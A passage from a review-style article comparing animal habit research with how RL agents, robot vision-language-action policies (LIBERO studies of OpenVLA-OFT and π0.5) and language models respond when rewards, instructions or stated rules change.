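*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) exposed trained DreamerV3 agents to abrupt changes in their simulations. In one task, a local change to a robot arm sharply increased the model's errors in predicting reward. The agent could use these errors to detect a change, but the experiment did not measure whether it adapts to a new reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) proposes that Dreamer choose its training samples differently after a sudden change, because uniform sampling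 may be inefficient for both its model and its policy.

### Simulating overtraining

LoCA experiments train agents until they perform well, but don't test the effect of training them long after that. Extra training can make rats fail a devaluation test they would otherwise pass. A simple cached-value agent doesn't reproduce this effect. Once its value for the left door has settled at 4, another million trips leave it at 4, and it still needs eleven trips to switch after A falls to 1. To simulate overtraining, researchers have to include something that keeps changing with practice.

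In the model by Han and colleagues, this is the certainty of the habitual intention, which the agent averages with a goal-directed intention. They trained a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1,000 at the left exit and 500 at the right. Then they removed the left reward and changed the robot's goal image from the left exit to the right.

Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps clearly shifted to the right-hand exit in the first two trials after the change. The shift was weaker after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some robots started towards the left-hand exit and then turned around. Longer training had made the habitual intention more certain, which gave it more weight in the average. However, the robots kept learning during these trials. A robot that went left in the first trial received no reward, so its choice in the second may partly reflect relearning.

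Longer training also delayed full recovery. A strong habit can explain the robots' first choices, but it doesn't fully explain this delay. As recovery went on, the habits of the robots with the most training became less certain, and these robots relied more on the goal-directed intention. But that intention also took longer to adjust, possibly because training keeps it close to the habit.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain habits as the result of compression. Their agent has a control policy π, which chooses the actions, and a simpler default policy π₀. Both are recurrent networks with the same inputs. Training maximises

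E[R] − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) is the KL divergence of the control policy from the default, and λ sets the weight of these costs. The agent can keep the costs low by putting its most common behaviour into the default policy and departing from it only when that earns enough extra reward.

The researchers trained this agent to navigate to two goals, one more common than the other, and gave it a cue showing the current goal. The default policy learned to ignore the cue. The complete agent still went to the rarer goal when cued, but when the researchers disabled the control policy, it always went to the common one. The argument about compression predicts this loss of sensitivity to the goal, which occurred here even though the default policy's inputs included the goal.

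In a separate navigation task, agents trained with these compression penalties needed fewer attempts to find the shortest path to new goals than agents trained without them. Penalties that stop one part of an agent from responding to a goal cue can therefore help the agent as a whole relearn faster.

Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated contingency degradation. The longer the agent had trained with reward, the longer it kept pressing a lever after pressing stopped making a difference. With more training, the default policy gives pressing a higher probability, and departures from that policy are penalised more heavily. If the default probability of pressing is 50%, an agent that always rests has a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.7 from the default policy. If the probability is 99%, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Disabling the default policy weakened the effect of long training. Since the agent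 received feedback throughout, this simulation tests the speed of relearning rather than immediate sensitivity.

Both models have a built-in term that keeps habitual and goal-directed behaviour close together. The simulations show how such a term could produce the effects of overtraining, but not that longer training alone would make an ordinary network insensitive to a changed reward.

### Loss of plasticity

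Long training can also make a neural network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists it among the practical problems of deep reinforcement learning. Loss of plasticity slows relearning, which is separate from whether an agent responds immediately to a changed reward. But an agent with this problem may resemble one with a strong habit, because it keeps acting as before long after the reward has changed.

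We can imitate the problem in the hall by reducing the cached-value agent's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. The agent then switches doors after 110 trips through the left door instead of 11. At either rate, it still chooses the left door first after the visit to A's room. Conversely, a frozen goal-conditioned policy has no plasticity but can still respond immediately to a new goal.

The two problems are harder to separate in LoCA, because agents such as DreamerV2 have to train their models during Phase 2. If a network had become unable to learn T1's new reward, the agent would fail even if it planned perfectly. An experimenter can check for this by training a fresh network on the same data. If the fresh network learns the new reward much faster, the earlier training has probably damaged the old network's ability to learn. Loss of plasticity was probably not the main reason DreamerV2 failed,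 because its model learned T1's new reward correctly in the experiment with the emptied buffer.

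## Do robot policies follow a changed instruction?

DreamerV2 had to learn from experience that T1 had lost its value, but we can give a vision-language-action model the new goal in words. If we change "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the butter", the policy receives the new instruction with its next camera image, and its weights stay frozen. If the arm then goes to the butter, the policy has shown immediate sensitivity.

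Most of the tests use LIBERO, the simulated household tasks on which a policy without instructions did well in three of the four groups. In the Object group, the robot arm puts one of several groceries in a basket. In the Spatial group, it picks up a bowl from a particular place, and in the Long group, it completes tasks with more than one step. The Goal group uses the same arrangement of objects for several tasks. The policies tested include OpenVLA-OFT and three related models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Each began as a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and then learned from recorded demonstrations how to move a robot.

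### Blank, replaced and meaningless instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first reworded the instructions for ten policies. Success rates fell by about 25 percentage points on average, less than for most other changes they tested, such as moving the camera. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Either it interpreted the new wording correctly or its actions depended little on the instructions.

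Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT relies on its instruction by leaving the instruction blank. The policy still did about as well as before in the Object group, and its success dropped substantially only in the Long group. This suggests that it makes little use of the instruction outside the Long group, but a policy with no instruction can do no better than carry out the scene's usual task. Replacing the instruction is a fairer test because the usual task is then wrong.

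Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction and the condition for success to a different object in view. Success fell to nearly zero, and the drop was especially severe for OpenVLA-OFT. The arm usually carried out the original task. In one example, the object in the instruction was butter, but the arm put the alphabet soup in the basket.

Fei and colleagues' results suggest that these policies use language at least some of the time, although the team concludes that they tend to ignore it completely. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object tasks but only 53.2% of Goal tasks. Rewording couldn't hurt a policy that ignored the words, so OpenVLA-OFT must have been using them in the Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do.

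In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx", and the arm moved almost exactly as before. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the dressing's usual place and grasped at air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They present these as qualitative observations, so we don't know how often each one happened.

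They did measure success on other changes, with 50 attempts per task. OpenVLA (the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT), π0 and π0.5 all do well on standard LIBERO, where success rates above 90% are common, but success fell to 0.0% under some of the changes. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual position, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. When objects were moved in the Goal group, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none.

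Moving an object doesn't change the goal, since the robot should still fetch the same thing. Like the exchange of rooms in the hall, it changes the action needed to reach the same outcome. Zhou and colleagues also combined two familiar instructions, to put a bowl on the stove and to turn the stove on. The policy could do either alone but consistently failed when given both in a single instruction.

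### Success rates for six models

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the changed requests from LIBERO-PRO, with ten requests per group and 50 attempts at each request. The table gives success rates in per cent. The models' developers reported the rates for the original tasks, except for the π0.5 rate, which Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed request, Object | Changed request, Goal | Changed request, Spatial |
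|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 62.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 55.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 54.8 |

A score of about 10% usually means the policy nearly always succeeded at one request and almost never at the other nine. In the Object group, π0 and π0-FAST succeeded only when asked for alphabet soup. In the Goal group, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, TurboVLA and π0-FAST succeeded in at least 90% of attempts to turn off the stove but almost never at any other request.

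The higher scores in the Spatial group follow the same pattern. π0 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts at five of the ten requests and in at most 16% of attempts at four others. These policies may succeed mainly when the new request happens to suit something they already do.

### What a score without instructions means

RoboCasa is another set of simulated household tasks, in which a robot moves objects between places such as cabinets, drawers and microwaves. Lian and colleagues trained one policy on images alone and another on images and instructions, then tested both on 24 of these tasks. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, and the one with instructions in 47.8%.

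Most RoboCasa scenes must be enough to identify the task, as in three of the LIBERO groups, so a good score on RoboCasa is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. The policy given instructions may still use them, but we would have to change them to find out.

Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of policy on recordings of real robots and tested them on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look quite different from the recordings. The policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of its attempts, while the one without succeeded in almost none. They report that the two policies had fitted their training data about equally well, but the one with instructions had evidently learned something useful from the words.

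Their proposed training method, LangForce, rewards movements that reveal which instruction the robot received. It uses the identity

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

where a is the movement, v is the camera image and ℓ is the instruction. The left side compares the policy with one that sees only the image. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement. If the arm reaches for the mug whatever we ask, its movement gives no clue to the instruction and both sides are 0.

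LangForce estimates the two policies with one network by adding 64 learned tokens, which collect information for the part of the network that generates movements. Each token can use information only from what comes before it. In one pass, the learned tokens come before the instruction, so they contain information from the image alone. In another pass, they come after the instruction and contain information from both the image and the instruction. The robot needs only the second pass to act, so the method doesn't slow it down.

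LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv. Adding the tokens without the new objective gave 57.5% on SimplerEnv, so most of the gain there came from the objective. On a real robot arm, LangForce picked up the right vegetable and put it away in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. With a block whose colour was not in the demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 9 out of 30.

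The test with the unfamiliar block is the most relevant of these, and the policy still failed in 21 of 30 attempts. On familiar tasks, some of the improvement could come from better grasping, though Lian and colleagues chose simple pick-and-place tasks for the real robot to make this less likely.

### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, because success rates don't show where the arm went when it failed. In the Object group's demonstrations, each requested object is in a fixed place, which they call its training place. They chose five scenes and asked for an object that was no longer in its training place.

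Suppose a scene normally comes with a request for soup, and the new instruction asks for butter. A policy that relies on the scene will go to the soup. A policy that has learned to associate the word "butter" with a certain place will go there, even though another object is there now. Only a policy that finds the butter in the image will go to the butter. The table shows how often each model did each of these.

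| Model | Attempts | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA mostly took what Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut, while the three π models took the instruction shortcut. π0's arm nearly always responded to the new instruction but never went to the requested object. Checking only whether its behaviour changed would make π0 seem sensitive to its goal, while counting only successes would make it seem to ignore the instruction, like OpenVLA-OFT.

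Fei and colleagues' description of policies that continue the original task therefore fits OpenVLA-OFT well but not π0, though they studied both models.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 121 of 200 attempts but, unlike the others, sometimes reached the object in its new position (42 attempts).

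### Two pathways inside π0.5

A transformer processes words and image patches as tokens, and its attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. Zhang and colleagues moved an object and measured the attention from the tokens of its name to the patches that showed it in its new position. This attention was 6.4 times the average for the image in π0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.5 times in the four other models they measured.

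Somewhere in its network, then, π0.5 had linked the object's name to the object's new position, yet its arm usually went to the old one. The network might never have used this information to choose a movement, or the information might have influenced the movement too weakly to determine it.

To decide between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention along two pathways from the instruction to the arm. On the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the tokens that generate the movement then attend to the image tokens. On the direct pathway, the movement tokens attend to the instruction directly. Blocking either pathway leaves the image and the instruction unchanged.

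The count of reaches excluded two of the five tasks, in which the moved object stood where another object had been in training. The unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, and in none with the grounding pathway blocked. Blocking the direct pathway instead raised the number of reaches to 64, and raised the number of completed tasks, counted over all five, from 15 to 81. So information about the object's position was already affecting the arm, and the direct pathway was counteracting its effect.

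Blocking both pathways gave only 4 reaches, so the extra reaches depended on the grounding pathway. The results held in a repeat with 250 attempts per condition, where blocking the grounding pathway cut reaches from 35 to 0 and blocking the direct pathway instead raised them to 71.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway blocked. The object in these scenes is where it was during training, so the movement is the same whether the policy locates the object or relies on its position from training. A test on familiar scenes therefore could not have revealed the conflict between the two.

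Zhang and colleagues also gave the movement tokens a different instruction from the image tokens. In the alphabet soup task, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 attempts when the movement tokens received the correct instruction. When they received an instruction for another object, or none at all, this fell to 9 in each case. The remembered location apparently comes through the direct pathway. The pathways may not be completely separate, though, because information from the image can also reach the instruction tokens that the movement tokens use.

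π0 reached none of the moved objects in 200 attempts, with or without the direct pathway blocked. It doesn't seem to have a suppressed ability to find the object, at least not one that blocking the pathway can release.

### Correcting the movement as it forms

π0.5 generates each sequence of movements by starting from random noise and adjusting it in several steps. At each step, the network predicts an adjustment v. Zhang and colleagues calculate how v would differ without each pathway, then use

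ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

in its place. Here v_g is the contribution of the grounding pathway and v_d that of the direct pathway. The correction strengthens the first and removes the second. It requires no further training, and nobody has to tell the robot where the object is.

With moved objects in the Object group, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. On the original tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each call to the policy also took longer, about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

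The correction helped less when the request changed. Success rose from 29.6% to 34.3% on average across the three groups, and from 10.6% to 14.8% in the Object group. The correction also depends on what the network has already learned. For barbecue sauce, the name didn't direct attention to the right object, and the correction produced no additional reaches in the object-swap test. In the Goal group, π0.5 with the correction reached half of the objects that had moved more than 30 centimetres. A push towards the object's true position, which the experimenters supplied, raised this to 81%.

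A simpler approach is to increase the whole instruction's influence on the robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method that does this, called CAG, and it made π0.5 slightly worse at reaching moved objects. For the alphabet soup, reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly went to the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Increasing the instruction's influence had also strengthened the policy's learned association between the soup and its old location.

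All of these experiments were LIBERO simulations with one robot arm. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the correction using some of the starting positions they later tested on, but the correction still raised the reach rate from 18.2% to 42.5% on attempts where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose it.

### Which words change the movement?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced how particular words affect π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as left and right, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

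Wulff and Cangelosi's main technique, attribution patching, estimates the results of a slower but exact method, activation patching. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network once with the original instruction and once with the altered one. The researcher then repeats the altered run, but replaces one layer's activity with its activity from the original run. If this changes the error in the predicted movement, that layer carries information that matters to the prediction. Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects from the network's gradients. Wulff and Cangelosi used these estimates for every layer and checked some of the layers with activation patching.

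Reversing directions or deleting instructions strongly affected both GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, but naming an absent object had comparatively little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' observation that an arm may grasp whatever is in the usual place. The effects were mostly in the early layers of GR00T N1.7, but in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

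The results for individual layers of π0.5 are less reliable. The correlation between gradient estimates and exact patching was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates in several layers were far too small and had the wrong sign. Wulff and Cangelosi recommend caution about using the quicker gradient estimates without checking them, but offer no method for making a policy follow its instructions better.

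Their experiment also can't show that either model used the words correctly, because they compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration. If an instruction changed from the left plate to the right plate, a model that followed it perfectly would have had a large error. Strong sensitivity to direction could therefore mean that the model followed the new instruction or that the change merely disrupted its predictions. Testing which is true would require letting the robot act on the altered instruction and seeing which plate it chose.

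### Is this a habit?

Overtrained rats can fail a devaluation test that they would have passed earlier in training. To show the same effect in a robot policy, a study would have to test it at several stages of training and see it follow changed instructions at first and then stop, which none of these studies did.

OpenVLA-OFT may never have learned to find the object named in an Object instruction, because each training scene already identified the task. If so, stopping its training earlier wouldn't help. It would need demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions, and Lian and colleagues recommend collecting these.

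Training on robot data can destroy some abilities. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a named object when the object moves. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability after their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO demonstrations. In Lian and colleagues' examples, their ordinary policy could no longer hold a coherent conversation, while the LangForce version could still solve a math problem. But PaliGemma had never controlled a robot arm. π0 lost a way of connecting words with objects, and there is no evidence that it had ever used that connection to choose its movements.

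π0.5 looks more like an animal with a habit. It can connect the name with the object, but a stored response usually prevails, and blocking the source of that response makes the arm go to the object more often. Similarly, damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum restored goal-directed control in overtrained rats. Still, we don't know that π0.5 was ever better at finding moved objects. It may have learned both responses at the same time, since either would have been correct in every familiar scene. The stored response also depends on the instruction, so π0.5 isn't simply repeating one movement whatever we ask.

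### More varied training

A policy can learn to use its instructions when the training data make them useful. Lian and colleagues' policy with instructions did this in LIBERO's Goal group, where the scene doesn't identify the task. But it had been trained on those instructions, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

π0.5 provides some evidence about new requests. Zhang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-CF, which asks for unusual but possible actions in LIBERO scenes, including picking up added objects such as a banana or an apple. π0.5 went first to the banana in 58%, 2% and 52% of attempts in three different scenes, but to the apple in no more than 6%. It reached the added objects 15.5% of the time on average. It can evidently follow some requests that its LIBERO demonstrations didn't teach, but success depends heavily on the object and where it stands.

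Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance of moved objects partly to its more diverse training data. This is plausible because π0 and π0.5 were later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues found the difference in attention before that training. But the models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data.

The kind of variety in the training data also matters. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 recordings with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, distracting objects and wording. Its success rate across their whole benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but for reworded instructions in the Goal group it rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%. The arm's movements in these recordings came from the original LIBERO demonstrations, so the policy had seen many new versions of each scene but no new goals.

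## Do language models change course when a rule or goal changes?

The robot policies often had only one instruction for each scene during training, so training did little to teach them what the words meant. Language models learn from a far wider range of instructions, and even a model with frozen weights can learn about a new goal from its context (the prompt and the conversation so far). For example, its choices may start to fail, or a user may state new payoffs or replace an old rule.

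### When the better choice changes without notice

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two planets, E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. At first E won 80% of the time and V 20%. Later these odds could reverse, or both planets could win half the time. The researchers told the models that the better planet might change several times, but not when. The prompt listed all earlier choices and results, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

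Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each of two schedules. The odds changed once the model had picked the better planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials if it hadn't. In the fixed schedule, the odds cycled in the same order, favoring E, then neither planet, then V. In the random schedule, each change was equally likely to lead to either of the other two sets of odds. The models received feedback throughout, so the game measures relearning, as other reversal tasks do, although the models' weights never changed.

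In the table, perseveration is the average number of consecutive trials on which the player kept choosing the previously better planet after a change. The figures for people come from earlier research.

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
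| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a loss much less often than people did. Even the better planet loses one time in five, so a low switching rate isn't necessarily a fault. The number of wins is more informative. A player choosing at random would win about 125 of 250 trials under any of the odds. DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer than that on both schedules, and GPT-5.2 won slightly fewer on the fixed one. A slow learner can choose the worse planet more often than chance because the odds change soon after a player finds the better planet, but stay the same for the full 16 trials if the player stays with the worse one.

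On the random schedule, the models persevered longer but also won more. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good total score can hide rigid behaviour. The schedules may explain part of this result. In the fixed schedule, the two planets take turns being the better one. In the random schedule, the same planet becomes the better one again a quarter of the time, and a player who never switched is then right. By the paper's definition, those correct choices seem to count as perseveration. The count can also continue past the next change in the odds, since no set of odds lasts more than 16 trials and DeepSeek-V3.2's average count was above 16.

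To find out why the models persisted, Wang and colleagues fitted simple learning models to their choices. One is the rule for cached values with two learning rates:

Q ← Q + η₊(r − Q) after a win, Q ← Q + η₋(r − Q) after a loss

Here r is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On the fixed schedule, the estimate of η₋ was 0.026 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.117 for GPT-5.2 and 0.260 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.755 for people. Suppose the value of E has risen to 1 and the value of V is 0. With these rates, E's value drops below V's after 27 losses in a row for DeepSeek-V3.2, six for GPT-5.2, three for Gemini 3 Flash and one for people. (DeepSeek-V3.2's rate is so close to 0 that the 27 is very uncertain.)

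Gemini 3 Flash learned from losses about as fast as from wins, so slow learning from losses can't be the whole explanation. Its choices were much more consistent than people's, meaning that even a small difference in value nearly always decided them. A second fitted model suggests that a win on E may also lower the value of V, an effect that was strong in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a reversal, a player like this has to unlearn both the high value it gave the old planet and the low value it gave the new one.

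The fitted values describe the pattern of choices, but nobody examined the networks to see whether they store such values. Wang and colleagues also caution that fits of such simple rules can include the effects of other processes, such as a player's guess that the odds have just changed.

### Copying the most frequent action

A language model may also repeat an action just because it appears often in the model's context. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with Google's Gemma 2 models in a game with ten buttons that paid different amounts. They gave the models histories of random button presses, with the last press repeated up to 100 more times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time.

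The small model's behaviour resembles Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's account of habit, in which repeating an action strengthens it whatever the result. But the model had never made the repeated choices. They were in its prompt, and deleting them would remove the preference. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this bias towards repeated actions comes from pretraining, in which models learn to continue text. Reinforcement learning on the game reduced the bias but did not remove it.

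The larger model had a different weakness. It favoured the best-paying button it had already tried and left many of the others untested. With ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned before each press. Without reasoning, models of every size tried only about 25%. Such an agent would do well while the payoffs stayed the same, but it might never discover that an untried button had become the best.

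Copying could also explain some of DeepSeek-V3.2's persistence, because its history soon fills up with the same letter. Wang and colleagues mention repetition as a possible influence that their fitted models leave out. Researchers could test this by replacing the list of past choices with a summary, such as "E has won 12 of 30 trials". If the model then switched sooner, the repeated letters probably contributed to its persistence.

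### A stated rule that stops being true

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, added a rule to a reversal task. Before each game of rock-paper-scissors, models chose to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, choosing the weaker opponent (Sam, for example) gave a 70% chance of winning, 15% of tying and 15% of losing. For the next 40, the odds reversed and the other opponent was the better choice.

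The researchers tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, all current in January 2026. Each model played with and without a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", and with extended reasoning on or off. When given the rule, all four were insensitive to the reversal to some degree. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid, whereas Gemini 3 Flash adapted better and Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied by model.

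The models had plenty of evidence that something had changed. If the odds against Sam went from a 70% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing to the reverse, each loss would be nearly five times as likely as before. Three more losses than wins would then favour a reversal by about 100 to 1, and reaching that margin would take five or six games on average.

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt attribute the rigidity to the rule because they also ran the task without one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the models would not have adapted perfectly even then, since GPT-5.2 took 7 to 11 trials on average to leave the old planet without a misleading rule. That delay is still far short of near-complete rigidity over 40 trials, though the comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues had told their models to expect changes.

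The preference for Sam came from a sentence in the prompt, and the same frozen weights behaved differently without it. Nobody had trained the models to choose Sam, so this rigidity is not a trained habit. A model that trusts the sentence may treat each loss to Sam as bad luck, in which case it is pursuing the right goal (to win) with an outdated belief about how to achieve it. A habitual agent would keep choosing Sam even after accepting that Alex was now the weaker player.

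To distinguish these cases, the experimenter could tell the model after the reversal that Sam has been practising and now wins most games. If the model immediately chose Alex, its earlier rigidity must have depended on the rule. The experimenter could also ask the model before each choice which opponent is weaker. A model that answered "Alex" and still chose Sam would look much more like an animal acting out of habit.

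Training may still have contributed more generally by teaching models to trust statements in a prompt. If so, the most rigid models failed to respond to feedback because they relied so heavily on instructions. Behaviour analysts have long observed that people, too, adapt less to changed payoffs when they are following a rule.

### New payoffs without feedback

A test of a language model resembles devaluation more closely when the experimenter states the new value of an outcome and the model chooses before it sees any results. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) turned experiments on people into written puzzles of this kind. In one puzzle, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50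 dollars, so room 2 is the better choice.

In the reward version, the player then starts in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars in the chest. The chest in room 6 holds the same amount as before. Back in the lobby, the player should now choose room 1. In the transition version, the chests stay the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, so room 1 again becomes the better choice. These are the same two changes we made in the hall with two doors, but here each side has an extra room.

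The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect. The last row covers a second kind of reward change, which requires a new policy and not just a new path.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | davinci-003 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best path, nothing changed | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Reward changed, new path | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Transitions changed | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
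| Reward changed, new policy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 did at least as well after the first kind of reward change as it did without any change, so its mistakes there are poor evidence that it kept pursuing an old goal. The score for davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell by about half, which looks more like insensitivity. Every model did badly in the last row, but we can't tell how much of this came from the change and how much from harder puzzles. Scores also varied widely within each task, so small differences mean little.

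These puzzles also lack the training phase of a devaluation experiment. The models read about all the rooms and rewards in a single conversation, so they had no practised response to overcome. Momennejad and colleagues think the models may have passed the simpler puzzles by retrieving a route given in the prompt and changing one step. No known study has repeated these puzzles with current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

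A newer experiment does involve a response learned in training. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game that appears in many textbooks. If both prisoners cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Ong also wrote a version that swapped the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". A player that follows the payoffs should swap its answer too.

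Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both older models, 20 times in each condition and recorded only the first move, before any feedback. When the prompt named the game, both models cooperated every time in both versions. Ong then tried a second wording that left out the name, and a third that also replaced prison with lost dollars and called the two actions X and Y. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or Y in the third wording.

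| Model | No name, standard | No name, swapped | Neutral, standard | Neutral, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0% | 35% | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0% | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 10% | 15% | 11% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Both models could evidently follow the payoffs when the wording was neutral. The familiar words seem to have triggered the answer that usually goes with them, and both models' reasoning cited tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating. Of the language model results so far, this one most resembles a habit, because a cue from training controlled the choice even though the stated payoffs had changed.

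Other explanations are possible, though. GPT-4o sometimes misstated the swapped payoffs in its reasoning, so it may have misread them. "Cooperate" is also a sensible choice for a selfish player in a single round of the swapped game, since it leads to a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does. Choosing it counts as rigidity only because the same models chose the unselfish option in the standard game.

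Payoffs can also change in the middle of a task. In *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025), an agent plans part of a trip by calling a series of priced software tools and must finish as cheaply as possible. Some tools combine several steps and may cost slightly more or less than the separate steps would. In some runs, the prices change without notice. In others, the user announces a new preference, or a tool stops working.

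GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of the five-step tasks when nothing changed. Its success rate was less than 75% on the hardest tasks and about 35% when prices changed. The drop suggests that GPT-5 often failed to revise its plan, but an agent that noticed the new prices and chose the second-cheapest sequence would fail just like one that ignored them. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how often GPT-5 continued with the sequence that had been cheapest before the change.

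### Does reasoning make a model more flexible?

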